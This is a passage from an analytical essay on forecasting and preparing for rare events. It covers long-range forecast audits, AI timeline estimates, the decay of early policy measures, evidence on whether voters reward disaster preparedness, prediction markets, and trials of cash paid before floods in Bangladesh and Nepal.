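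Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists in borders and secession. They spent about a minute on each country. The table gives their average Brier scores and the score for always predicting no change.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
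| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did well. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, it was a false alarm 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes, and both groups gave only about a 40% chance to the changes that happened within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows much clearer principles than the politics of secession.

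These results show that some experts can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which hard sceptics had denied, but they don't support much broader conclusions. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success rests on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. And a nuclear specialist could work from a short list of known causes, such as whether a country had a weapons programme and felt threatened, whereas nobody knows which causes to consider for an event without precedent.

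The study's forecasts of nuclear war concern something closer to a transformative event. The nuclear specialists put the probability of a war within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred, they would have scored worse, and much worse on the logarithmic measure, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes because it penalizes forecasters for dismissing them. A good record in years without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of who would have foreseen one.

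### Right about what, when, and with what consequences

Technology forecasters have a better record of predicting what will be invented than when. Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel, a magazine article and a think-tank report. Ten senior US Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier audit of 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 found the same pattern, with about 80% of forecasts about computers and communications correct and less than half of those about everything else.

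The grading was generous. A predicted technology counted as achieved if anyone in the world had a finished and tested system, offered one for sale, or used one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti also left out statements too vague to judge. More seriously, as they admit, they didn't count technologies that nobody predicted, so an army's forecasts could score perfectly even if they missed a weapon that later defeated it.

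A forecast could also pass this test if the technology appeared twenty years early. Kott and Perconti report that Fye and colleagues, in a 2013 audit, were much stricter about dates. They accepted a forecast only if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval, so a twenty-year forecast could be off by six years either way. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones. The stricter date rule probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 14%, but not all of it, because the two audits also used different forecasts and judges. Even the six-year error that the stricter rule allows is most of the eight years that the canal country needs to build its new tax.

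Governments most need to know a technology's consequences, which these audits hardly assess. Three of Kott and Perconti's five sources predicted that swarms of armed drones would destroy targets on the ground. To act on that, a defence ministry would also have needed to know whether drones would help attackers more than defenders, and how many fewer tanks to buy. Kott and Perconti graded only whether a technology existed, since its military effect may stay unknown until there is a war. In Tetlock's data, forecasters who expected more countries to get nuclear weapons were hardly any more likely to expect a nuclear war, a small hint that forecasting an event and forecasting its consequences are separate matters.

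### AI forecasts that have come due

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to human survival. The 169 participants included domain experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests. They had incentives to persuade each other as well as to be accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The experts remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, most of all about AI.

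By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Those 38 covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's full analysis, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

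The experts seem to have been less wrong than the superforecasters about AI. Longterm Wiki, a reference site with machine-written summaries, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. When an event happens, a forecast of 9.7% has a Brier score of 0.82 and one of 24.6% has 0.57, so both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would score 0.25. The comparison is a little unfair, because averaging only over events that happened leaves out any advances that forecasters rightly doubted. The AI questions also weren't independent, since one burst of progress in language models could settle several of them. The check covers three years at most, so it doesn't test any forecast for 2050.

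Forecasters still seem to be underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks are standard sets of test problems, so these results are weaker evidence about when AI systems will transform an economy than about what they can do in tests. Experts could underestimate test scores and still overestimate how much those scores matter outside the laboratory.

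The design of a question can also make forecasts easy to misinterpret. One question asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, so her answer of 25% would not mean that she gave rapid progress a 25% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

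### How far current AI forecasts disagree

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. The table shows four forecasts that have changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives the figures for the survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, and the earlier figure for Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The later Metaculus figure comes from the site's own list of questions.

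| Source | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 (2022 survey) | 2047 (2023 survey) |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour, covering whole occupations | 2164 (2022 survey) | 2116 (2023 survey) |
| Metaculus | A general AI that passes a set list of tests, including robotics | About 50 years away | October 2032 (July 2026) |
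| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (early 2026) |

Kokotajlo's milestone, the Automated Coder, is the narrowest. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo moved his median by more than a year within three months. The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

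The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a more demanding milestone to arrive much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance that most panellists will agree AGI has arrived by 2100 was 80%. Combined with the experts' median date, this implies a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

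Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power is a stronger signal because these independent methods agree. But the methods are less independent than they look. People who answer surveys or forecast on Metaculus read the same benchmark results, and very likely each other's forecasts, so one mistaken inference could move them all. The forecasts also haven't moved uniformly earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus forecasts in 2025 were for about five years ahead, but the July 2026 forecast of October 2032 was for more than six years ahead.

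Their verdict on the methods is harsher. The field has almost no resolved forecasts with which to check whether a stated 20% really means one time in five. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. In the AI Impacts survey, different ways of asking about the same milestone moved the answer by ten to fifteen years. Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement but not all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

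However, a minister doesn't need the experts to agree on a year. A median forecast of 2047 is compatible with a one-in-ten chance that the event arrives within five years, which may be more than enough to justify a precaution under the cost-loss rule. The early end of the range matters more for that decision than the median, which newspapers usually quote, but the records provide the least evidence there about whether forecasters can be trusted.

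### Forecasting an event and forecasting what a policy will do

Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997, each of whom puts the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea within ten years at 18%. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Each pair of probabilities multiplies to 18%, so the two forecasters will get the same Brier score whatever happens.

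The two forecasters would give a government quite different advice. Suppose an aid programme would make the regime certain to survive. On the first forecaster's figures, the aid would raise the chance of a North Korean bomb from 18% to 90%. On the second's, the chance would rise only to 20%. The government can't use a forecaster's record at predicting events, however excellent, to decide whom to believe about the aid.

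Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about AI forecasts. A government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given measure would change that chance, and they think this is one reason governments have used forecasts so little. They recommend conditional forecasts for different investment or diplomatic policies, although nobody could check the forecasts for policies the government did not choose. The audits by Tetlock and by Kott and Perconti scored forecasts of events, so they provide no direct evidence that anyone can predict a policy's effects decades later.

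### How long an early measure lasts

To predict the effect of an early measure, a government also has to predict whether the measure will still be in place when the event comes. The philosopher Christian Tarsney generalizes this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers an act that puts the world into a better state, and assumes that each year there is some chance that an unrelated event wipes out the difference. For example, a later parliament might repeal the law, or other governments might pass the same law anyway, so that the early act no longer makes a difference.

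If the yearly chance of such an event is *r*, the share of the effect that survives *t* years is on average

(1 − *r*)^*t*.

If *r* is 5% a year, the share that survives twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the share that survives fifty is 8%. The result depends heavily on *r*. At 1% a year, 82% survives twenty years, and at 10% only 12% does. Nobody has measured *r* for laws meant to prepare for a transformative event, and it may change over time. A new tax, for example, may be most vulnerable at the first election and fairly safe once people are used to it.

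In the cost-loss rule, decay lowers *e*, the share of the loss that the measure averts. The canal country's tax reform would avert half the loss if it were still in force when the ships leave. If it has a 5% chance of repeal each year and the ships leave in year 15, it has a 46% chance of surviving until then, so *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.23. The threshold for acting rises from 2% to 4.3%, still well below the commission's 10%. Decay is a reason to set a higher bar for early measures and to design them to last. *AI & Policy 1/3* recommends processes that renew themselves, such as the regular review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also warns that giving a new institution too much power may provoke a later government to close it, which would raise *r*.

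People usually reply to Tarsney's challenge that even a small remaining chance of success can justify acting if the stakes are large. If a measure costs 1 billion and would avert a loss of 100,000 billion, it is worthwhile even with a one in 50,000 chance of making the difference. Tarsney accepts the arithmetic, and in his models acting for the far future can be the better choice despite the decay. But he points out that the result may then depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical benefits, and many people think it unreasonable to base a decision on such probabilities.

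Another, more practical objection is that nobody has shown that forecasters can estimate probabilities that small. Tetlock's participants could not choose a value between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were 0, so even the best long-range study can't show whether experts can tell one in a hundred from one in 50,000. An equally small chance of doing harm would cancel the benefit. *AI & Policy 1/3* gives the example of an independent check on military AI that hampers an army at a key moment in a war. The objection is much weaker against the canal reform, because the commission's 10% and the 46% chance of survival are both large enough for ordinary judgement. But the government still has to introduce the tax, and keep it for up to fifteen years, while the ships keep coming and voters see no reason for it.

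## Election returns and surveys: do voters reward preparation?

Many political scientists think democracies prepare too little because voters reward help after a disaster and ignore the work that would have prevented it. On this account, a politician who wants to be re-elected does better to wait. The best-known evidence comes from American presidential elections, and it is good evidence of how people voted but much weaker evidence of what they want.

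### Votes for relief and votes for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used federal accounts, which list spending by county and programme, to classify each programme as relief or preparedness based on its description. Relief included compensation for lost crops and grants to families, while preparedness included flood-control works, firefighter training and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

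For each county, Healy and Malhotra added up each kind of spending per person over the three years before an election and compared it with the vote for the president's party. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings and the party's previous result in the county. This let them test whether the party did better when a county had recently received more than usual.

An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote share of the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and even the top of the 95% confidence interval was only about a seventh of the effect of relief, so the data would probably have revealed a reward as large as the one for relief. The president's party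 also got no noticeable credit when a disaster struck a county that had received preparedness money in the previous election cycle.

### Where the figure of $15 comes from

Voters would be right to ignore preparedness if it did no good. Healy and Malhotra therefore estimated how much damage it prevents, in four steps:

1. An increase of 1% in a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle.
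2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so 1% more preparedness avoided 0.00105 × $47.0 billion, or about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle.
4. A levee goes on protecting people after four years. Healy and Malhotra assumed that protection wears out by 6% a year and that money earns 4% interest, which makes each cycle's benefit worth about 68% of the one before. Adding up all future cycles gives about $15.

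Under the cost-loss rule, spending is justified if it returns more than $1 per dollar. The estimate in the first step is uncertain, and its 95% range implies a final figure between about $3 and $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably achieve less because governments tend to pay for the most urgent work first. But even $3 would be a good return, and Healy and Malhotra seem right that the government was spending too little.

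### What the election returns cannot show

Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party at the previous election. Controlling for that earlier vote removes part of the resulting bias, but another factor, such as a president's visits to a stricken county, could still have raised both relief and the party's later vote.

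A more serious difficulty is that voters rewarded only relief that the government paid directly to individuals. Relief that benefited everybody, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness measures such as levees. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward it in that form. The returns may therefore show that voters like direct payments, and be weak evidence of whether they prefer relief to preparedness.

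Healy and Malhotra tested some other explanations. If voters remembered only recent favours, relief in the final year before an election should have won more votes than relief spread over three years, but the effects were similar. If voters credited the wrong president, they should still have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they did not. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. These tests cannot show what voters knew or thought, because the data cover votes and spending but not opinions or news coverage. Malhotra acknowledged in a 2020 article for Good Authority, a political science site, that he and Healy had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

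### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019) show in *Preventing Prevention* that fully rational voters could behave in much the same way. In their formal model of elections, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

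A made-up example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose the canal country needs a large sea wall, but voters cannot tell before the next election whether a large wall is needed or is just a way to enrich the minister's friends.

1. Of every 100 ministers, 80 are honest and 20 are corrupt. Each minister knows which she is, while voters know only the proportions.
2. Ten of the corrupt ministers want the money so badly that they build a large wall even if it costs them their office. The other ten would rather stay in office, so they build a small one.
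3. The honest ministers also want to stay in office. They expect voters to distrust a large wall, so all 80 build a small one.
4. A voter who sees a large wall can infer that the minister is corrupt, and votes her out. A voter who sees a small wall knows that 80 of the 90 ministers who build one are honest, or 89%. An untried challenger has only an 80% chance of being honest, so the voter keeps the incumbent.

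Ninety of every hundred ministers keep their jobs, but the honest ones all build less than the country needs, and voters know this. An honest minister who built a large wall would look exactly like the ten who steal, so voters would punish her. If all 80 honest ministers built large walls, a large wall would no longer be a sign of corruption and voters would have no reason to punish it, but no minister can make that happen alone.

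Short-sightedness and distrust need different remedies. A short-sighted voter undervalues a wall's future benefits, so the government could bring some benefit forward, perhaps with a promenade along the top, or spread the cost over many years. A distrustful voter already wants the wall, so telling her how much damage it would prevent tells her nothing new. An independent engineer's report and audited accounts would help her judge the minister. Borrowing to spread the cost could make her more suspicious, since a corrupt minister can steal borrowed money as easily as taxes.

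Healy and Malhotra's near-zero estimate is consistent with either explanation. Gailmard and Patty's model implies that voters punish incumbents who spend more than incumbents usually do. But the government spent only about a dollar per person on preparedness in the three years before most of these elections, so few voters can have seen spending large enough to make them suspicious.

### The warning that looks wrong afterwards

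A minister who builds a flood wall may get little credit for it, because if the wall works, voters never see the flood. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls this the prophet's paradox. He writes in *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward". People blame the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, but would have given him little credit for missing it. One critic of Tabarrok's work cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an exaggeration, although a treaty to cut the chemicals responsible was one reason the disaster did not happen. Many people similarly dismissed the repair of computer dates before 2000 as a waste of money.

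Tabarrok suspects that such incentives shaped official planning too. Britain's Covid inquiry found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a pandemic and neglected ways to prevent its spread.

Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, doubts that the paradox must lead to too little preparation. A politician who ignores a danger will probably lose her career if the disaster strikes. One who warns of it can word the warning as a conditional forecast, so that successful prevention doesn't appear to refute her. People may also value a precaution for its own sake, as a student who studies more because a teacher predicted failure may later be grateful. Levmore thinks politicians may sometimes overspend instead. A military build-up can provoke the threat that a leader warned of, and so make the leader look wise.

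The threat to a politician's career is weakest for rare events. If the canal commission's 10% is spread evenly over fifteen years, the ships have less than a 3% chance of leaving in any one four-year term. A minister who does nothing will almost certainly get away with it. Conditional wording protects her from looking foolish, but, as with the drained reservoir, the outcome won't persuade a sceptic that the danger was real.

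Levmore suggests paying for precautions with debt that the future beneficiaries repay, much as tolls can repay the cost of a bridge. This would make the canal reform less painful today and is a reasonable answer to short-sightedness. But the debt would fall due whether or not the ships left, and if they did leave, the country would be repaying it just when it was poorest. The minister would still get no credit for preventing a loss.

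### Could a market give the warning?

A market price might be a safer source of warnings than a politician, because traders don't stand for election. Levmore writes about capital markets but does not propose this. Tabarrok's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) includes prediction markets among its remedies. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a chance of about 10%. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026) recounts that 22 economists in 2008 called such markets a "potent research tool" and asked governments to remove unnecessary restrictions on them. The economists cited better forecasts of elections, printer sales and the weather. Those events recur and traders learn the results quickly, whereas someone who bets on the canal might wait fifteen years to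 be paid.

The price of a disaster contract also reflects how much traders would value money in the disaster, not only how likely the disaster is. The economist John Cochrane, in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011), an essay for Cato Unbound, explains that managing risk depends on probability weighted by how much an extra dollar is worth in each outcome. Suppose the true chance of losing the ships is 10%, and a dollar is worth twice as much to traders if the ships are lost. A contract that pays $1 if they are lost is then worth (0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 18 cents. The extra 8 cents are an insurance premium. Officials who read the price as a probability would think the danger nearly twice as great as it is. If the catastrophe would make money useless or keep the market from paying out, the price would instead understate the probability.

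Levmore shows that financial warnings can be self-defeating too. He imagines that a revered investor such as Warren Buffett expects poor returns from private equity firms, which buy stakes in companies outside the stock market, and so avoids them. Other investors follow him and withdraw their money. The firms can then afford only their best prospects, so their average returns rise and the prediction looks wrong.

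A government that acts on a market price creates the same problem as in the dam example, where no engineer could publish a correct failure risk. Suppose the chance of losing the ships is 15% at present tolls and 4% at half that level, and the government will halve the tolls once the price reaches 10 cents. Traders then have no correct price, because a price of 10 cents or more lowers the risk to 4%, while a price below 10 cents leaves it at 15%.

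Two separate contracts would work better, one for each toll policy, with all bets refunded on the policy that the government rejects. Their prices could be 15 cents and 4 cents at the same time. The minister could then cite an outside estimate that her policy reduced the danger by 11 points, which would earn her more credit than she would otherwise get. An outside price might also persuade distrustful voters that the measure was needed, though it couldn't show that she spent the money honestly. But because bets on the rejected policy are refunded, the 15% estimate would never be tested, and voters would have to trust it while watching a canal full of ships. A market might improve the warning, but it would do little to reward policymakers who heed it.

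### What voters say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra inferred preferences from votes without measuring them. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, using weighted, nonrandom samples. They told respondents that relief is spending after a disaster, that prevention is spending before one, and that more of either might mean higher taxes. The table gives the main results from 2021, with scores from 0 to 1.

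| Measure | Prevention | Relief |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned it before the survey raised it | 30% | 33% |
| Wanted "much more" spending on it | 29% | 22% |
| Would give it priority over the other | 69% | 20% |
| Average rating of arguments for it | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Support for giving it priority, after arguments for it | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| The same, after arguments for both | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Rise in "definitely vote for" when a governor spends more on it | 9.9 points | 1.5 points |

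In the test behind the last row, each respondent judged four imaginary governors seeking re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention, and another had refused to do so. The other two had faced a similar choice about relief, and one of them had refused. On average, spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The study contains no votes for real candidates, so it does not support the claim in Georgia Tech's summary, *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), that Americans act on these opinions by voting for candidates who put prevention first.

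A broad range of respondents preferred prevention to relief, including most Trump voters, most people with little trust in government and most people who rejected reliance on experts. Covid does not seem to explain this preference. Support for more prevention spending was 6.6 points lower in 2023, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, and found twelve state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of these (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. The difference means little, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Supporters may also have waited until the measures were likely to pass. Experts called the flood risk in California's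 Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The last statewide poll had put support at 60% among those who had made up their minds, so at least in this case people voted roughly as they had said they would.

### Impatience or doubt?

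Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. This shows less enthusiasm than the other survey, in which 69% of respondents chose prevention, but 48% is still far above the roughly 6% of federal spending on the two that went to preparedness, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures.

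Bechtel and Mannino found no relation between having lived through a flood and wanting more protection, whether they relied on what respondents reported or on records of damage and injuries where they lived. Information had more effect. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that better preparedness could have reduced the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than the $44 million average of those who read nothing about it, a small increase given the size of the claimed savings.

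Price also mattered surprisingly little. Respondents considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million of damage each time a river flooded, which the dam's critics said happened once every ten years. At that rate the dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so it would pay for itself in one year if it cost $2 million and in seven if it cost $14 million. On a scale with a maximum of 100, average support was about 68 for the $2 million dam and 63 for the $14 million dam. Support was about 6 points higher among people who described themselves as highly patient than among the least patient, which is some evidence of short-sightedness.

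When voters reject preparation, however, it is hard to tell whether they are impatient or doubt that the government will deliver. Suppose a plan requires a household to pay $100 now for protection worth $300 in ten years. If the household discounts the future at 5% a year, the protection is worth $184 today, and it should vote for the plan. If it discounts at 12%, the protection is worth only $97, and it should vote against the plan. But a household with the 5% rate should also vote against the plan if it thinks the government has only an even chance of delivering, because that halves the protection's value to $92.

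The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews have studied this distinction. Bechtel and Mannino cite their work as showing that support for long-term reforms depends partly on whether people trust the institutions that will carry them out, since people may discount promises they don't expect those institutions to keep. If so, a dedicated fund or a respected agency could win support that urging voters to think ahead would not. The canal government might do better to promise that the new tax will go into a reserve that ministers can't divert to other uses.

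The evidence on trust is mixed. Bechtel and Mannino found that people with more political trust were no more supportive of preparedness. General trust may be too broad a measure, because someone who trusts the government may believe its promises of relief as readily as its promises of protection. In the survey by Gilens and colleagues, respondents found the risk of corruption a weaker reason for preferring relief than several other reasons. This counts against distrust as the main obstacle, but it does not refute Gailmard and Patty, because in their model voters like prevention but distrust a politician who offers unusually large amounts of it.

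### Can the surveys and the votes both be right?

The election returns and the survey can both be right because they measured different situations. The survey told respondents that its imaginary governors had spent money on prevention. Real voters may never hear of a flood-control grant, and if they do, they have to weigh it against everything else the president has done. A referendum avoids both problems by asking people about one named project, without requiring them to credit any politician. Popular measures may therefore pass as referendums and still win no votes for the officials behind them.

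Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Officials who believe this have little reason to publicize their prevention work. If they don't publicize it, voters won't reward them for it, which seems to confirm their belief.

Voters might reward preparation if it is well publicised. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities might have differed in other ways.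 The result is also hard to reconcile with their finding that bigger projects earned no more votes, unless local involvement makes a project more visible than money alone does.

The surveys probably overstate support, since a hypothetical tax costs the respondent nothing. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the public doesn't want prevention. The claim that presidents gain little by providing it holds up much better, and that claim matters more to a minister who wants to keep her job.

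### When the event has never happened

Floods and storms recur, so they are much easier to study than the loss of a canal's traffic or the arrival of a transformative technology. Healy and Malhotra could estimate that each dollar of preparation avoided $15 of damage only because thousands of counties had suffered disasters with different amounts of preparation. For an event without precedent, neither voters nor officials have past data on what a dollar of preparation achieves.

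The support that Gilens and colleagues found is also less certain to extend to unprecedented events. They described prevention as spending "ahead to prevent a future disaster", and people already accept that floods happen and that levees can hold back water. People disagree about whether an unprecedented event will happen and whether the proposed measure would work, so a survey that assumes both leaves out most of the disagreement. Bechtel and Mannino's result on exposure is somewhat encouraging because people who had never suffered a disaster were about as willing to prepare as those who had. However, even people without that experience knew that such disasters happen to others.

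Voters are likely to distrust spending on a forecast transformative event more than spending on flood protection. If a levee seems suspiciously expensive, they can compare it with levees elsewhere or wait for the next flood to test it. They can't do either with a new agency for an event that may never come, and an honest minister would find it harder to distinguish herself from one who wants a larger department.

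Cost also matters. American voters did not punish presidents for preparedness spending of about a dollar per person, which many of them probably never noticed. Everybody in the canal country would notice an income tax, so its ministers cannot conclude from the election returns that voters would forgive a large reform. Voters would probably overlook the cheaper first steps, such as training inspectors and compiling a register. The American elections of November 2026 can offer at most an early hint of how voters will treat politicians who prepare for AI.

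A disaster can change what voters will support, as Katrina did in California, but such moments pass quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% ranked flood protection as the top concern, although part of that fall may be because respondents could name only one concern instead of two. For an unprecedented event, a smaller accident or a disaster in another country would be the nearest equivalent, and a government would need its plans ready before public attention moved on.

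## Field trials of acting on a warning

Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparation by comparing counties that happened to receive different amounts of it. In the past decade, aid agencies have come closer to an experiment by sending cash to poor households when forecasters expected a flood, drought or harsh winter. Researchers have compared those households with similar ones that got the money later or not at all.

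Agencies call acting on a warning anticipatory action, or forecast-based financing. Before the season starts, donors put money in a fund, and the agencies agree on a forecast threshold and on who will receive what. If a forecast crosses the threshold, the agency pays without anyone having to decide again whether the danger is serious enough.

### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The UN's emergency fund had agreed to pay for such a scheme along the Jamuna river in northern Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-stage trigger. The first stage required a better than 50% chance that the river would exceed a flow expected about once in five years and stay above it for three days. The forecast met that condition on 4 July 2020, and staff of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, began telephoning households to check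 their details. The second stage required a forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. The forecast met this condition on 11 July, which released the money.

WFP sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households by mobile phone. The payment was worth $53, according to the Anticipation Hub, a website for people who run such schemes. More than half the households got the money on 14 July, and on average it arrived a week before the local flood peak. In the severe flood of 2019, cash from the same UN fund reached households 100 days after the peak.

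The control group was unplanned. WFP had time to contract only one of the country's 16 mobile payment companies, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing, even if they were on the same lists and in the same villages as households that were paid. Pople and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households due to receive the cash and 2,235 that were not. In the table, the figures for paid households are the average for unpaid households plus the estimated effect of the payment.

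| Outcome | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Took some action to prepare before the flood peak | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |
| Went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate three meals the day before, three months on | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction from 0 to 10, three months on | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The largest effect, on days without food, is also among the least certain, because it comes from a smaller survey in which people recalled the flood five months later. By then, the unpaid households had caught up in children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in paid households were eating better, with a food score about 14% higher. This is odd because adults' diets had not clearly differed three months after the payment.

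Households with a working account may also have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. The paid group was slightly better educated, and there were no data on income or wealth from before the flood. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the effects on welfare were similar, but those on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. The researchers also cannot tell whether people moved their animals because they had cash or because the payment warned them of the flood.

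The more serious limitation for a government deciding when to act is that the study compares early money with no money, so it can't show that the same 4,500 taka would have done less good in August.

### The same money, earlier or later

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of a flood warning or at least a month after the flood peak. Both groups got the same warning and the same amount, $115 in Nepal in 2022 and $41 in Bangladesh in 2024. WFP ran the programme, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

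A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had been paid, its members were eating slightly better, with a food score 2.4% higher, and relied about 7% less on emergency ways of stretching their food. They were also less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. In Bangladesh, they had borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more. Once the other villages had been paid too, the groups looked alike. In the last survey, the only clear difference in food or mental health was that the early group in Bangladesh still relied 4% less on emergency measures. Early payment had no lasting effect on assets or earnings.

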